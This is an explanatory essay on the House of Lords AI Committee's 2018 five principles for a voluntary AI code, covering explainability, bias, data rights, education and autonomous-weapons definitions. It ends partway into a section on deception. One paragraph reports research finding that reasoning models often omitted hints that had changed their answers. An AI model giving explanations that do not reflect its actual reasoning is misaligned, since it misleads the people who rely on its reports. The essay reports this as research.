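# The House of Lords' five principles for an AI code (2018)

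## The committee, the five principles and the proposed code

In *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) suggested five ethical principles for the people and organisations that build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The principles concern the common good, intelligibility and fairness, data rights and privacy, education, and a ban on giving machines autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The last principle is the best known. The Committee offered them as the starting point for a voluntary code of conduct, the "AI code", that companies and public bodies in every sector could sign, and left others to draft it.

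The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. A select committee is a small group of its members who investigate a subject, question witnesses and publish a report with recommendations. It cannot make law or give ministers orders. The government normally replies and, according to UK Parliament's guide to select committees, has undertaken to do so within two months when possible. However, a procedural note on a different Lords committee, UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the European Affairs Committee (EAC)*, states that "there is no obligation for the Government to respond". Ministers can also reply without conceding much. In *How not to respond to a committee report*, Norton (2015), himself a peer, complained that the government had taken more than two months to reply to an earlier Lords report and that its reply was "notably inadequate"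 in both length and content.

Everything the Committee proposed depended on persuading others to act. It published its report on 16 April 2018 and had received the government's reply by 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The full House debated both on 19 November.

### The inquiry

The Lords appointed the Committee, a temporary body of thirteen members, on 29 June 2017 to examine the "economic, ethical and social implications" of progress in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and a partner in a law firm, chaired it, and its members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. The Committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Its members also visited DeepMind, the Google-owned AI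 company in London, and took a lesson in programming a neural network.

Clement-Jones later spoke of the report's "74 recommendations" in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018) reproduces from the official record. Some of the 74 entries in the printed list are conclusions rather than recommendations, and the first is mostly a remark about press coverage of AI. The last two concern the AI code.

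The Committee discussed superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human cognitive abilities, but judged the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It heard from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, in its first session. But in its 2018 report it found "little to no" progress towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, citing evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Unless the Committee stated otherwise, it used "AI" in the report to mean narrow systems that perform specific tasks. Several witnesses had complained that Hollywood and the newspapers kept public attention on remote threats. Some of them had a stake in the matter, since they feared a public backlash against their field like the one against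 genetically modified crops.

Members described the same shift of attention in the Lords debate. Clement-Jones said the Committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but not blindly optimistic either. Croft recalled, in Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, that conscious machines and killer robots had kept him awake at the start. He later came to think those risks were "probably more than a generation away" and lost sleep instead over present uses such as targeted political advertising. His mental picture of AI had changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card. The Committee was thinking about data, jobs and automated decisions when it drew up the five principles, including the fifth, which can sound out of context like a rule for a machine uprising.

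### The text of the principles

The Committee set the principles out in paragraph 417 of its report:

1. Those who develop artificial intelligence should do so "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI systems should "operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use artificial intelligence "to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities".
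4. So that they can "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside artificial intelligence", all citizens "have the right to be educated".
5. "The autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" is something that should "never be vested in artificial intelligence".

The report describes this education as a right that citizens already have, whereas UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), a notice published the same day, states that they "should have the right" to it.

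Much of the principles' language was in circulation before the report came out. On 27 February 2018, two weeks before the Lords ordered the report to be printed, Croft presented ten rules for AI at a policy seminar in London, according to *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing* (Middleton, 2018). The list in Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'* has a counterpart for each of the Committee's five principles, and four are nearly word for word the same. Croft used "transparency" where the Committee used "intelligibility", and his rule against giving AI the autonomous power "to hurt or destroy" did not mention deceiving. His rules that AI should reduce inequality and should augment human labour rather than replace it have no equivalent among the five. Croft sat on the Committee, so he may have shaped its draft, or he may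 have been trying out in public what the members had already agreed in private.

### Why the Committee wanted a code

The government had said that it wanted the UK "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution", but witnesses gave the Committee figures on spending and graduate numbers abroad that made this seem optimistic. The chip company Nvidia pointed to a $5 billion commitment by the government of one Chinese city, Tianjin, and to an estimated $20–30 billion of AI research investment by Baidu and Google. Microsoft compared 300,000 computer science graduates in a single year in China, and as many again in India, with 7,000 in the UK. The Committee concluded that vague talk of the UK "leading" in AI was "unrealistic and unhelpful". It admired the narrower aims of Canada, which was trying to win researchers back from the United States, and Germany, which was concentrating on manufacturing.

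The Committee chose ethics as Britain's role in AI. It thought the US government was uninterested and the American industry was too dominated by a few firms for a debate among equals. It saw few signs that China wished to limit what the state could do with the technology. Britain, by contrast, had strong university departments in computing and the humanities, well-known law firms, a financial technology sector for trying out ideas, and the BBC. Croft wrote in a blog post, quoted in Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018), that the new framework was most likely to come from Europe "with its strong foundation in Christian values", because Silicon Valley companies "seek the minimum regulation and maximum freedom". The Committee also wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework with other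 countries, and a domestic code would give the UK something to bring to it.

Companies and other organisations already seemed to be writing their own principles separately. IBM's chief executive had proposed three in January 2017, and Sage, which makes accounting software, had announced five that June. DeepMind had set up an "Ethics & Society" unit, and engineering and standards bodies had their own guidance. Kriti Sharma of Sage told the Committee that she had taken her company's principles to 1,500 AI developers in London, and that the effort would fail if Sage, SAP and IBM each worked "in silos". When members asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how his company made sure that its staff knew and complied with its ethical principles, he struggled to answer, saying that "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The Committee doubted that he was alone, and worried that ethical principles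 would become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise".

The government's effort had slowed too. In May 2016 it published a Data Science Ethical Framework for consultation, with six principles for data scientists in the public sector, such as starting from a clear user need and keeping data secure. Over a year later Jerry Fishenden, a specialist in digital government, found no sign of any consultation or improvement. Officials announced an update in November 2017, but the Committee still cited the slow progress as a reason to doubt that the Digital Charter, the government's newer programme to agree norms for the online world, would produce a usable code.

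According to the Committee's evidence, some public services were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament, Lord Hollick, another member of the Committee, reminded the House that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, and that the Information Commissioner had ruled that the deal failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. With a shared code, hospitals would at least know what kind of deal was acceptable.

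### How the code would have worked

The Committee assigned the code to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the government had announced in its autumn 2017 budget. The Centre was to write and promote it "with a degree of urgency". The AI Council (a planned industry body) and the Alan Turing Institute (the national research centre for AI) would contribute. But in November 2018 Clement-Jones was still asking ministers when the Council would be operating and whether the Centre would have the resources it needed.

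Beneath the five principles, the Committee wanted guidance for organisations as a whole, then questions and checklists for the people who design, develop and use AI systems day to day, with examples of how the guidance should work in practice. Some sectors would need their own variations, with similar language and branding so that a patient or a bank customer would recognise the same scheme. Signatories would also need to have considered setting up an ethical advisory board, a light requirement because a company could decide against one and still comply.

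Organisations would then sign up voluntarily. The Committee did not want the code to be statutory, "at least initially", but it thought consumers should be able to trust that someone outside the signatory companies was monitoring them. The Centre, or a similar body, could check whether signatories kept to the code and advise those that fell short. In more extreme cases it might withdraw its "seal of approval". This was the only penalty in the design, so the scheme depended on the public recognising the seal and caring about it. The code could later become the basis for legislation, if necessary.

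The formal recommendation covers less than this description. Recommendation 74 covers the drafting, the sector variations, the advisory boards and the possibility of making the code statutory. It omits the five principles, the outside overseer and the seal. The overseer and the seal appear only in paragraph 418, where the Committee hedged them with "could" and "may". A government could therefore have accepted recommendation 74 in full without endorsing any of the principles or appointing anyone to check compliance.

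### Whether a voluntary code could work

Mike Lynch, a British software entrepreneur, told the Committee that voluntary measures were impossible in this field because "there is no agreement and precedent for what is and is not acceptable". People would answer the open questions differently, so two companies could sign the same text and do opposite things. He thought only legal frameworks and suitable regulation would work.

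By contrast, Eileen Burbidge, a partner in the venture capital firm Passion Capital, argued that companies that could show they had ethics boards, reviewed their policies and understood their principles would attract clients, partners and consumers more readily than less transparent rivals. The Committee clearly liked this argument and described ethics as "good business sense".

Burbidge's argument was a prediction, and the Committee offered no figures to support it. It also depends on customers being able to tell a well-governed company from one that only describes itself well. The Committee had evidence on that point, but used it in discussing how to tell consumers that AI was making decisions about them. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority had warned members that few people recognise the logo that marks targeted online adverts, and the Committee called the scheme behind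 it, AdChoices, "largely ineffective". A seal for ethical AI could easily have been just as ineffective.

Lynch's objection is the stronger of the two, but it does not by itself justify legislation. If nobody agrees on what is acceptable, Parliament will also struggle to define it. The Committee found that few of the witnesses who discussed regulation had a clear idea of the specific rules they wanted, and Chris Reed, a professor of commercial law, thought a single regime for all AI "inappropriate and impossible". A code could help produce agreement on what is acceptable, using checklists and worked examples much as the law uses precedent, but it could not bind a company that chose to stay out. The Committee accepted this limitation for the time being. It considered blanket AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and left enforcement of existing law to existing regulators, such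 as the Information Commissioner.

In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, Giddens described the same proposal in much grander terms. He compared big technology companies to the kings whose abuses the English charter of 1215 was meant to stop, and presented the five principles as the main elements of "an overall charter for AI". The comparison captures the Committee's worry about concentrated power, which runs through its report and led it to ask for a review of data monopolies. But it makes the code sound stronger than it was, because under the Committee's plan Google and Facebook could have declined to sign up and carried on as before, an option King John did not have. Giddens did expect the charter to "frame practical interventions by governments", which puts his version closer to Lynch's law than to Burbidge's market.

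## What the first four principles ask

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence listed the principles without explaining what each would have required of a company that signed the AI code, so readers have to infer this from the earlier chapters of the 2018 report. Those chapters cover data and intelligibility at length but barely cover the common good. Many of the tasks they describe fall to ministers, regulators and hospitals rather than to AI companies.

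### The common good

The first principle sets developers the goal of serving the common good. No chapter defines that term, but two passages suggest what the Committee meant. It wrote in Chapter 6, on living with AI, that everyone must have access to the opportunities AI provides, and in Chapter 9, on policy, that the public deserve reassurance that nobody will use AI to exploit or manipulate them. Neither passage includes a test for whether a developer has met the principle. The Committee thought the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation might check whether signatories kept to the code, but gave it no standard for judging this principle.

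Future Advocacy, a think tank, warned in evidence to the Committee that trials of semi-automated lorry convoys could threaten an industry with 2.2 million employees. Convoys might also make freight cheaper, which would benefit consumers. A developer and a lorry driver could therefore honestly disagree about whether the convoys served the common good. The principle gives no way to weigh cheaper freight against lost jobs, or to decide whether the developer may assume that someone else will retrain the driver.

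Other parts of the report contain narrower tests that look more workable. Martin Severs, medical director of NHS Digital, wanted companies to demonstrate "societal benefit" from patient data as they used it. The Committee wanted universities and research councils to withhold money from AI researchers who could not explain how their work might be misused and how they would prevent it. In both cases, someone can refuse to provide the data or the grant. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, agreed with the Committee's proposal but said its peer review already assessed ethical issues.

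Ministers endorsed the general aim in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They wanted AI to "work for the benefit of everyone" in the UK, a smaller group than the "humanity" of the first principle. They were less forthcoming about inequality. The Committee had asked for a plan, and ministers pointed to their digital skills programmes and said they were recruiting a new chair for the Social Mobility Commission, an advisory body whose four members had all resigned over a lack of progress.

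### Intelligibility

Chapter 3, on designing AI, divides intelligibility into technical transparency and explainability. Technical transparency lets experts see how developers built a system, for instance by reading its source code. But an expert who has read the code may still not know why the system refused a particular applicant, because that also depends on the applicant's data and how the system processed it. An explainable system can present the information and logic behind a decision in a form people can follow.

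The Committee thought full technical transparency was difficult or even impossible for some systems, and often unhelpful to the public. It preferred explainability for citizens and consumers. In safety-critical fields, however, it wanted regulators to have the power to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. The most accurate systems are not always the easiest to follow. A decision tree is a series of simple branching questions that a person can trace. A deep neural network can be more accurate with enough of the right data, but it passes its input through many layers of calculation, and even its developers may not know which factors settled the result.

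In paragraph 105, the strictest passage in the 2018 report, the Committee said it was unacceptable to deploy any system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The Committee acknowledged that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until researchers found a solution. Whoever deploys a system must meet this requirement before it has harmed anyone. The Committee did not say who would decide whether an explanation was full, or whom it had to satisfy. It did accept that people need different levels of detail, since the owner of a self-driving car might ask why it chose a certain route while a crash investigator would want to know far more.

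The Department of Health and Social Care objected to the recommendation. According to the UK Government, many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and accepting the recommendation could disrupt work already under way. The department said too much emphasis on transparency could "deny patients access to an important component of their care". It preferred to explain how much weight an algorithm gave to each input, and to use counterfactuals, which describe a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. In the Lords debate that November, Lord Clement-Jones called this "only qualified acceptance" of the need for transparency (Hansard, 2018).

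The department's reply partly missed the Committee's point. The Committee had already given up on full technical transparency in most cases, and a counterfactual is a kind of explanation. Their actual disagreement was about what a hospital should do with an accurate system whose decisions can be only partly explained.

Suppose a neural network reads chest scans and recommends a biopsy whenever its cancer score reaches 0.70. It gives one patient a score of 0.82.

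- **Technical transparency:** The developer hands over the code, the training records and the network's millions of internal numbers. An expert can check where the training scans came from and rerun the system. The numbers alone will not tell the expert, let alone the patient, why this scan scored 0.82.
- **Paragraph 105:** The system highlights a 9-millimetre lump and reports that its size and ragged edge raised the score. A doctor can check that against the scan. But the network may also have reacted to something it did not highlight, such as the make of the scanner, so the explanation may not be "full". On a strict reading, the hospital has to wait.
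- **Counterfactual explanation:** With a 5-millimetre lump and everything else unchanged, the score would have been 0.65 and the system would not have recommended a biopsy. The patient learns that size mattered, but not whether the network's use of size is medically sound. Other changes might have tipped the result too. The smallest change to an image may also be a scatter of altered pixels that means nothing to a doctor, so designers have to look for changes in features that doctors recognise.

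Researchers at the University of Edinburgh suggested to the Committee that regulators could license critical systems based on their results in standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally. The scanner would pass if it found enough cancers without too many false alarms. The patient with the score of 0.82 would get no reason for it, but would know that the system was usually right.

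The department had the better case on diagnosis. A biopsy eventually shows whether the recommendation was correct, and delay does harm. The Royal College of Radiologists told the Committee that AI could replace one of the two specialists who read each breast scan, in a short-staffed programme that screens two million women a year. Still, the department largely took the benefits for granted. John Fox, who had worked on medical AI for more than three decades, warned the Committee that many of the claims might be overblown. Paragraph 105 is more persuasive for decisions such as refusing a loan, where the lender may never find out that it was wrong and the applicant needs to know the reason to challenge the decision.

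Language models can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning was accurate. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the experiment exposed a gap in paragraph 105, which calls for full and satisfactory explanations but does not require them to be true.

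### Fairness

The second principle also requires fairness, which the Committee discussed mainly as a problem of biased training data. A system that learns to screen job applications from a company's past decisions will reproduce the prejudices in those decisions. The Committee noted that bias can come from data that misrepresents society, or from accurate data if society itself is unfair.

The Committee's remedies in paragraphs 119 to 121 suit the first problem better than the second. It urged developers to use "balanced and representative" data and recruit more diverse teams. It also asked the government to fund tools for auditing training datasets, through a new competition in the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund that would encourage applications by spring 2019. Industry would then be encouraged, and perhaps eventually legally required, to use the tools. The funding mattered because,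 as Kriti Sharma of Sage told the Committee, nobody had turned researchers' interesting work on bias into products.

However, if past hiring was biased, a representative record of it will be biased too. The Committee partly allowed for this by asking that the tools also check whether a dataset was likely to lead to "prejudicial decisions", but somebody would have to define prejudice first. "Balanced" and "representative" can also conflict. If a minority makes up 3% of the population, a representative set of 10,000 scans contains 300 from that minority, which may be too few for the system to learn from. Adding more would make the set less representative but possibly fairer.

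Unequal treatment can also be the purpose of a system. Ansgar Koene, a researcher on algorithmic bias, gave the Committee the example of software that identifies frail people so that doctors can treat them first. He distinguished this from bias that doesn't help with the task and that people notice only if they look for it. An audit can find the second kind but doesn't fix it. Google's photo software had confused black people with gorillas, and nearly three years later the company had simply switched off searches for gorillas.

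The UK Government accepted that datasets could reflect "structural inequalities" and promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute and train a more diverse workforce. It did not reply to the proposal for an auditing competition. Clement-Jones told the Lords in the November debate that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was starting a study of bias.

### Data rights and privacy

The third principle draws on Chapter 3 and on Chapter 7, the report's case study of healthcare. The Committee's main cautionary example there was the deal between DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust. In 2015 the two began developing Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury. The trust supplied patient records to test it, and the Information Commissioner later ruled against the trust. Both the Committee and the government acknowledged that Streams did not use AI. The third principle is about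 how people use AI, so read literally it would not have covered the case the Committee most wanted to prevent from happening again.

The deal also raised the question of what the public got in return. DeepMind gave the trust five years' free use of Streams. Doteveryone, a think tank, thought the case showed that public bodies lacked the competence to negotiate such agreements and were giving away valuable data. The Committee asked the NHS to publish a framework for sharing data by the end of 2018, covering anonymisation and patients' right to opt out. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to have the power to review major data deals that public bodies were considering. Ministers said work on NHS frameworks was continuing, but they did not commit to the deadline or respond to the proposal for the new ICO power.

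A few days before the Lords debate, Google absorbed DeepMind's health business. According to Hansard, Lord Hollick reminded the House that members visiting DeepMind had heard that Google had promised to keep the business within DeepMind and in London. Clement-Jones added that DeepMind was winding up the independent panel that reviewed its health work. A voluntary code would have depended on the same kind of promise from companies.

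Data trusts were meant to help organisations share data fairly and safely. The idea came from a 2017 review of the AI industry, written for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. Their data trust was a repeatable set of terms for sharing data and did not need to be a legal entity. The Committee supported the idea but objected that people whose data went into a trust would have no say in it, and suggested regular consultation or representatives to speak for them. The government said it would consider how to include such representation.

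The third principle protects "families or communities" as well as individuals. Data protection law mostly gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data is about, but one person's data often concerns others. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute gave the Committee the example of a phone call record, which involves the caller, the person called and the phone companies. A genetic test also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it.

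Anonymisation does not solve this problem. Thereaux warned that AI was very good at re-identifying people in anonymised data, but the Committee sided with the Information Commissioner, who thought anonymisation could be good enough. Even perfect anonymisation protects only the individual. An insurer could learn from anonymous records that people in one neighbourhood are expensive to cover and raise prices for all of them. The third principle seems to forbid this if the practice diminishes the community's privacy, but the Committee did not say what a community's privacy consists of or who could complain on its behalf. A data trust with real representation might have provided someone to make such complaints.

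#### Automated decisions after 2025

UK law has since moved away from the Committee's position on automated decisions. In 2018 the law barred organisations, with narrow exceptions, from making significant decisions about people by computer alone. The Committee worried that this protection was already too weak. Michael Veale of University College London had told it that humans usually make the most important decisions with a computer's help, for example in detecting child abuse, so the ban did not cover them.

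The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the data subject. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the remaining restriction covers significant decisions that rely at least partly on special category data, which is sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, along with most of the Act's other outstanding data protection provisions, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

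A lender that uses ordinary financial data can therefore let a computer refuse a loan more easily than before. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards are much weaker than paragraph 105, because they do not stop the lender from using a system that cannot produce a full explanation of its decisions. The tighter restriction could apply to the hospital scanner, which uses health data, unless a doctor plays a meaningful part in each decision. Veale's objection still stands, although rubber-stamping the result should at least not count as "meaningful" involvement. Erskine-Fox notes that the ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026.

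The Act also gives organisations more room to reuse personal data for training AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. This exposes another weakness in the third principle, which forbids people to "diminish" data rights but sets no baseline. If Parliament weakens those rights, a company can use the new freedom fully and still say that it has diminished nobody's rights.

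### Education

The fourth principle is odd in a code for organisations that develop or use AI. It gives citizens a right to education, which only the state can provide on the necessary scale. A software company could not comply with it or break it, except perhaps in whether it trains its own staff. The Committee therefore addresses its detailed proposals, in Chapters 5 and 6, mostly to the government.

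For schools, the main proposal was to put ethics back into the computing curriculum. Miles Berry, who had helped to design the curriculum introduced in 2014, told the Committee that the draft sent to ministers had included the risks that digital technology poses to individuals and society, but the final version covered them much less. The Committee wanted the original content restored throughout the curriculum without displacing the arts and humanities. Andrew Orlowski, a technology journalist, had complained that his children's primary school taught algorithms every week and history once or twice a term.

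Ministers replied that the curriculum already aimed to make pupils "responsible" users of technology, and that the computer science GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16, covered ethical and legal issues. But that exam is optional, whereas the Committee wanted the subject taught throughout the curriculum. The education secretary had also promised no changes to the national curriculum for the rest of that parliament beyond those already announced, which effectively ruled out the Committee's proposal.

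The government was more forthcoming about teachers. England had met only 68% of its recruitment target for new computing teachers between 2012 and 2017. Ministers had already announced £84 million to train 8,000 computing teachers, and the Committee asked them to act more urgently. The government replied that it had gone to tender in May 2018 for a national centre with at least 40 local hubs, and that courses of at least 40 hours would start in the coming school year. Forty hours might be enough to teach an existing teacher the new exam syllabus, but it is not much training for a subject that was changing so quickly.

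The Committee backed the National Retraining Scheme for adults, which the government had announced in 2017 with an initial £64 million for digital and construction skills. It wanted industry to match the public money, the closest it came under the fourth principle to asking anything of companies. Ministers said only that funding would be "an important consideration". Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of the professions, doubted that redundant lorry drivers would often have the education to retrain as software engineers.

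The principle is meant to help people flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically", but nearly all of these proposals concern the economic part. The Committee also heard evidence on the mental and emotional parts from Maja Pantic of Imperial College London, who blamed social media for shorter attention spans and serious mental illness among children, and expected AI to make matters worse. The government's closest answer was that compulsory relationships lessons would cover online risks such as cyberbullying and grooming. Those lessons might protect some children but would do little for an adult who has lost a job to a machine and is struggling to find another.

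## The fifth principle: no autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive

The fifth principle is the only absolute prohibition among the five. Under it, autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people should "never be vested" in AI, and the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence attached no exception for war, policing or consent. The third principle is also a prohibition, but whether a company has diminished someone's privacy is often a matter of degree.

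The fifth principle has no exceptions, so what it forbids depends heavily on what its words mean, and the Committee did not define them. It collected other people's definitions of an autonomous weapon and criticised the British one, but adopted none. It also did not explain "vested" or "deceive".

"Autonomous" can describe a machine that acts without a person approving each action, one that nobody can stop, or one that works out for itself how to carry out someone's wishes. "Power" can mean an ability or an authority. Self-driving cars are able to hurt people without anyone's approval, so if "power" means ability, the principle bans them, which the Committee showed no sign of wanting. If it means authority, the principle allows them, because nobody has authorised them to hurt people. The word "vested" suggests authority, since lawyers use it for powers that someone formally grants, as when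 Parliament vests powers in a minister. "Deceive" might require an intention to mislead, or only that someone ends up with a false belief.

### Brimstone, Patriot and Harpy

The Committee discussed weapons in paragraphs 334 to 346 of the 2018 report and admitted that it had not examined them as thoroughly as a full inquiry would. Its witnesses did not object to military AI for logistics or planning. They generally agreed that human control was the central issue with weapons, but "human in the loop" had many different meanings.

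The Ministry of Defence had defined "automated" and "autonomous" systems in September 2017, in guidance on unmanned aircraft. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its behaviour. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The Committee thought this could imply some level of sentience. The US definition requires much less. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.

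The two definitions give different results for three weapons that witnesses described to the Committee:

| Weapon | What a person decides | US definition | UK definition (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, a missile used by UK forces | The target, before launch | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Patriot, a US missile defence system | Whether to override the system's decision during a brief "veto period" | Autonomous, if it fires when nobody objects | Not autonomous |
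| Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radar transmitters | Where and when to launch it | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

Brimstone can change course to reach its target, but it does not choose the target. Patriot is a closer case because a person can still step in. The US wording covers any weapon that can attack without further intervention, so it still includes Patriot when a person could veto an attack but doesn't. None of the three understands anyone's intent.

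The witnesses disagreed about Harpy. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales told the Committee that it would count as an autonomous weapon, since it loiters over an area and decides which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and AI at the University of Sheffield, called it a relatively simple computational system and complained that "the term AI is running out of control" in the arms industry. He added that manufacturers play up the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down at the United Nations (UN). Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it looks for features that someone has told it to find, which would presumably exclude Harpy as well.

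Wilby and Sharkey were partly answering different questions. The US definition does not mention AI, so a simple machine can meet it, but the fifth principle applies only to AI. If Sharkey was right that Harpy is too simple to count as AI, it could select and destroy a target on its own without breaching the principle. The principle also protects only "human beings", so it might allow an attack on an unstaffed radar station but forbid one on a station with a crew. A drone that homes in on radar signals has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

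The 2017 guidance promised that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Under the ministry's own definition, this promise required the UK to give up nothing, because the same guidance stated that such weapons did not exist and might never exist. *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, placed the definition "in the realm of science fiction". The group warned that the UK could acquire weapons that select and attack targets without acceptable human control and still not count them as autonomous.

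### The missing definition

The Committee asked for a new definition of autonomous weapons that would bring the UK into line with "the rest of the world". It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to produce the definition within eight months, by mid-December 2018. At the time, twenty-two countries supported a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons and the UK government opposed one, but the Committee did not take a side.

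This is hard to reconcile with the fifth principle. The AI code was meant for public bodies as well as companies. Under a definition like the American one, any signatory would have had to give up weapons that choose and attack people by themselves. The Ministry of Defence could not have signed without accepting for itself the ban that ministers were resisting abroad. The Committee did not mention this problem, and may not have thought of the armed forces as signatories.

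"The rest of the world" did not have a single definition either. France counted only weapons with no link at all to the chain of command, while Switzerland included those that only partly replace a human in the use of force. Still, the British definition was far from those of most states at the UN, which, as Sharkey told Army Technology, used some version of the idea that an autonomous weapon operates without further human intervention once launched.

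In the UK Government's response of June 2018, the ministry said it had "no plans to change the definition". It pointed out that the UN's group of experts had not yet agreed on one and promised to keep taking part. It did not answer the Committee's argument that the British definition was itself an obstacle to agreement.

The Lords returned to the subject in 2023 with a separate committee on AI in weapon systems. The House set it up at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 inquiry, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). By then the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The ministry told the new committee that an overly narrow definition could quickly become outdated, a criticism that also fits the definition it had defended in 2018.

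*Proceed with Caution*, the weapons committee's report, proposed two definitions. Once activated, a "fully" autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon can make some decisions itself, in functions such as identification or interception. Harpy probably belongs in the first category, and Patriot in at least the second.

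The UK government refused again on 21 February 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Building a smarter smartbomb*, 2024), but was franker about why. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), it complained that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" at a time of war in Ukraine. It also objected that the proposed definitions described what a weapon could do and ignored the controls on it, so a ban might cover a system that its operators never allowed to act autonomously.

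The objection about controls has some force, since the same air defence system can be safe or dangerous depending on how its crew uses it. The fear of a treaty is less convincing, because the United States had a definition without a ban, and the UK could have defined the weapons and still opposed a treaty. In the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, said complexity should "not be a refuge but a rebuke". He asked peers how the government could help regulate something it would not describe even provisionally.

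Earl Attlee, a Conservative, was not worried about the refusal because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. But Parallel Parliament also records him warning against going willingly into full autonomy.

The government offered "meaningful human control" instead of a definition, and it achieves this control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Its June 2022 policy, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), required such involvement in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". This wording is close to the American definition, so the ministry had described the category without naming it.

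Under the government's policy, however, human involvement can come at any point in a weapon's life, including when people test it or set its limits. The 2024 response adds that fighting at sea or fast air defence might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. Ministers ruled out exceptions only for accountability, which they said "can never be delegated to a machine". If an officer were accountable for every death caused by a weapon that picks its own targets, the arrangement could satisfy the policy but would still breach the fifth principle.

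The government had not changed course by late 2026. When an MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) listed a UN resolution, work with NATO and an international process on responsible military AI, but included no definition or call for a ban. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the UK plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. That drone might not have counted as autonomous under the 2017 British definition.

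The UN talks that the ministry cited in 2018 have not settled the matter. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a conference of the treaty's member states failed to open negotiations on binding rules in November 2026, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definition needs an update.

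### Would the principle forbid Sarah?

The Committee's evidence on deception was mostly about people who use AI to deceive others. Members saw software at the BBC that could copy anyone's voice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge warned that tailored political messages would make it harder to tell persuasion from manipulation. John McNamara of IBM was more optimistic, and imagined an AI avatar that would use a voter's opinions to recommend a candidate. The Committee asked the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to commission urgent research into countering the use of AI "to mislead or distort public opinion".

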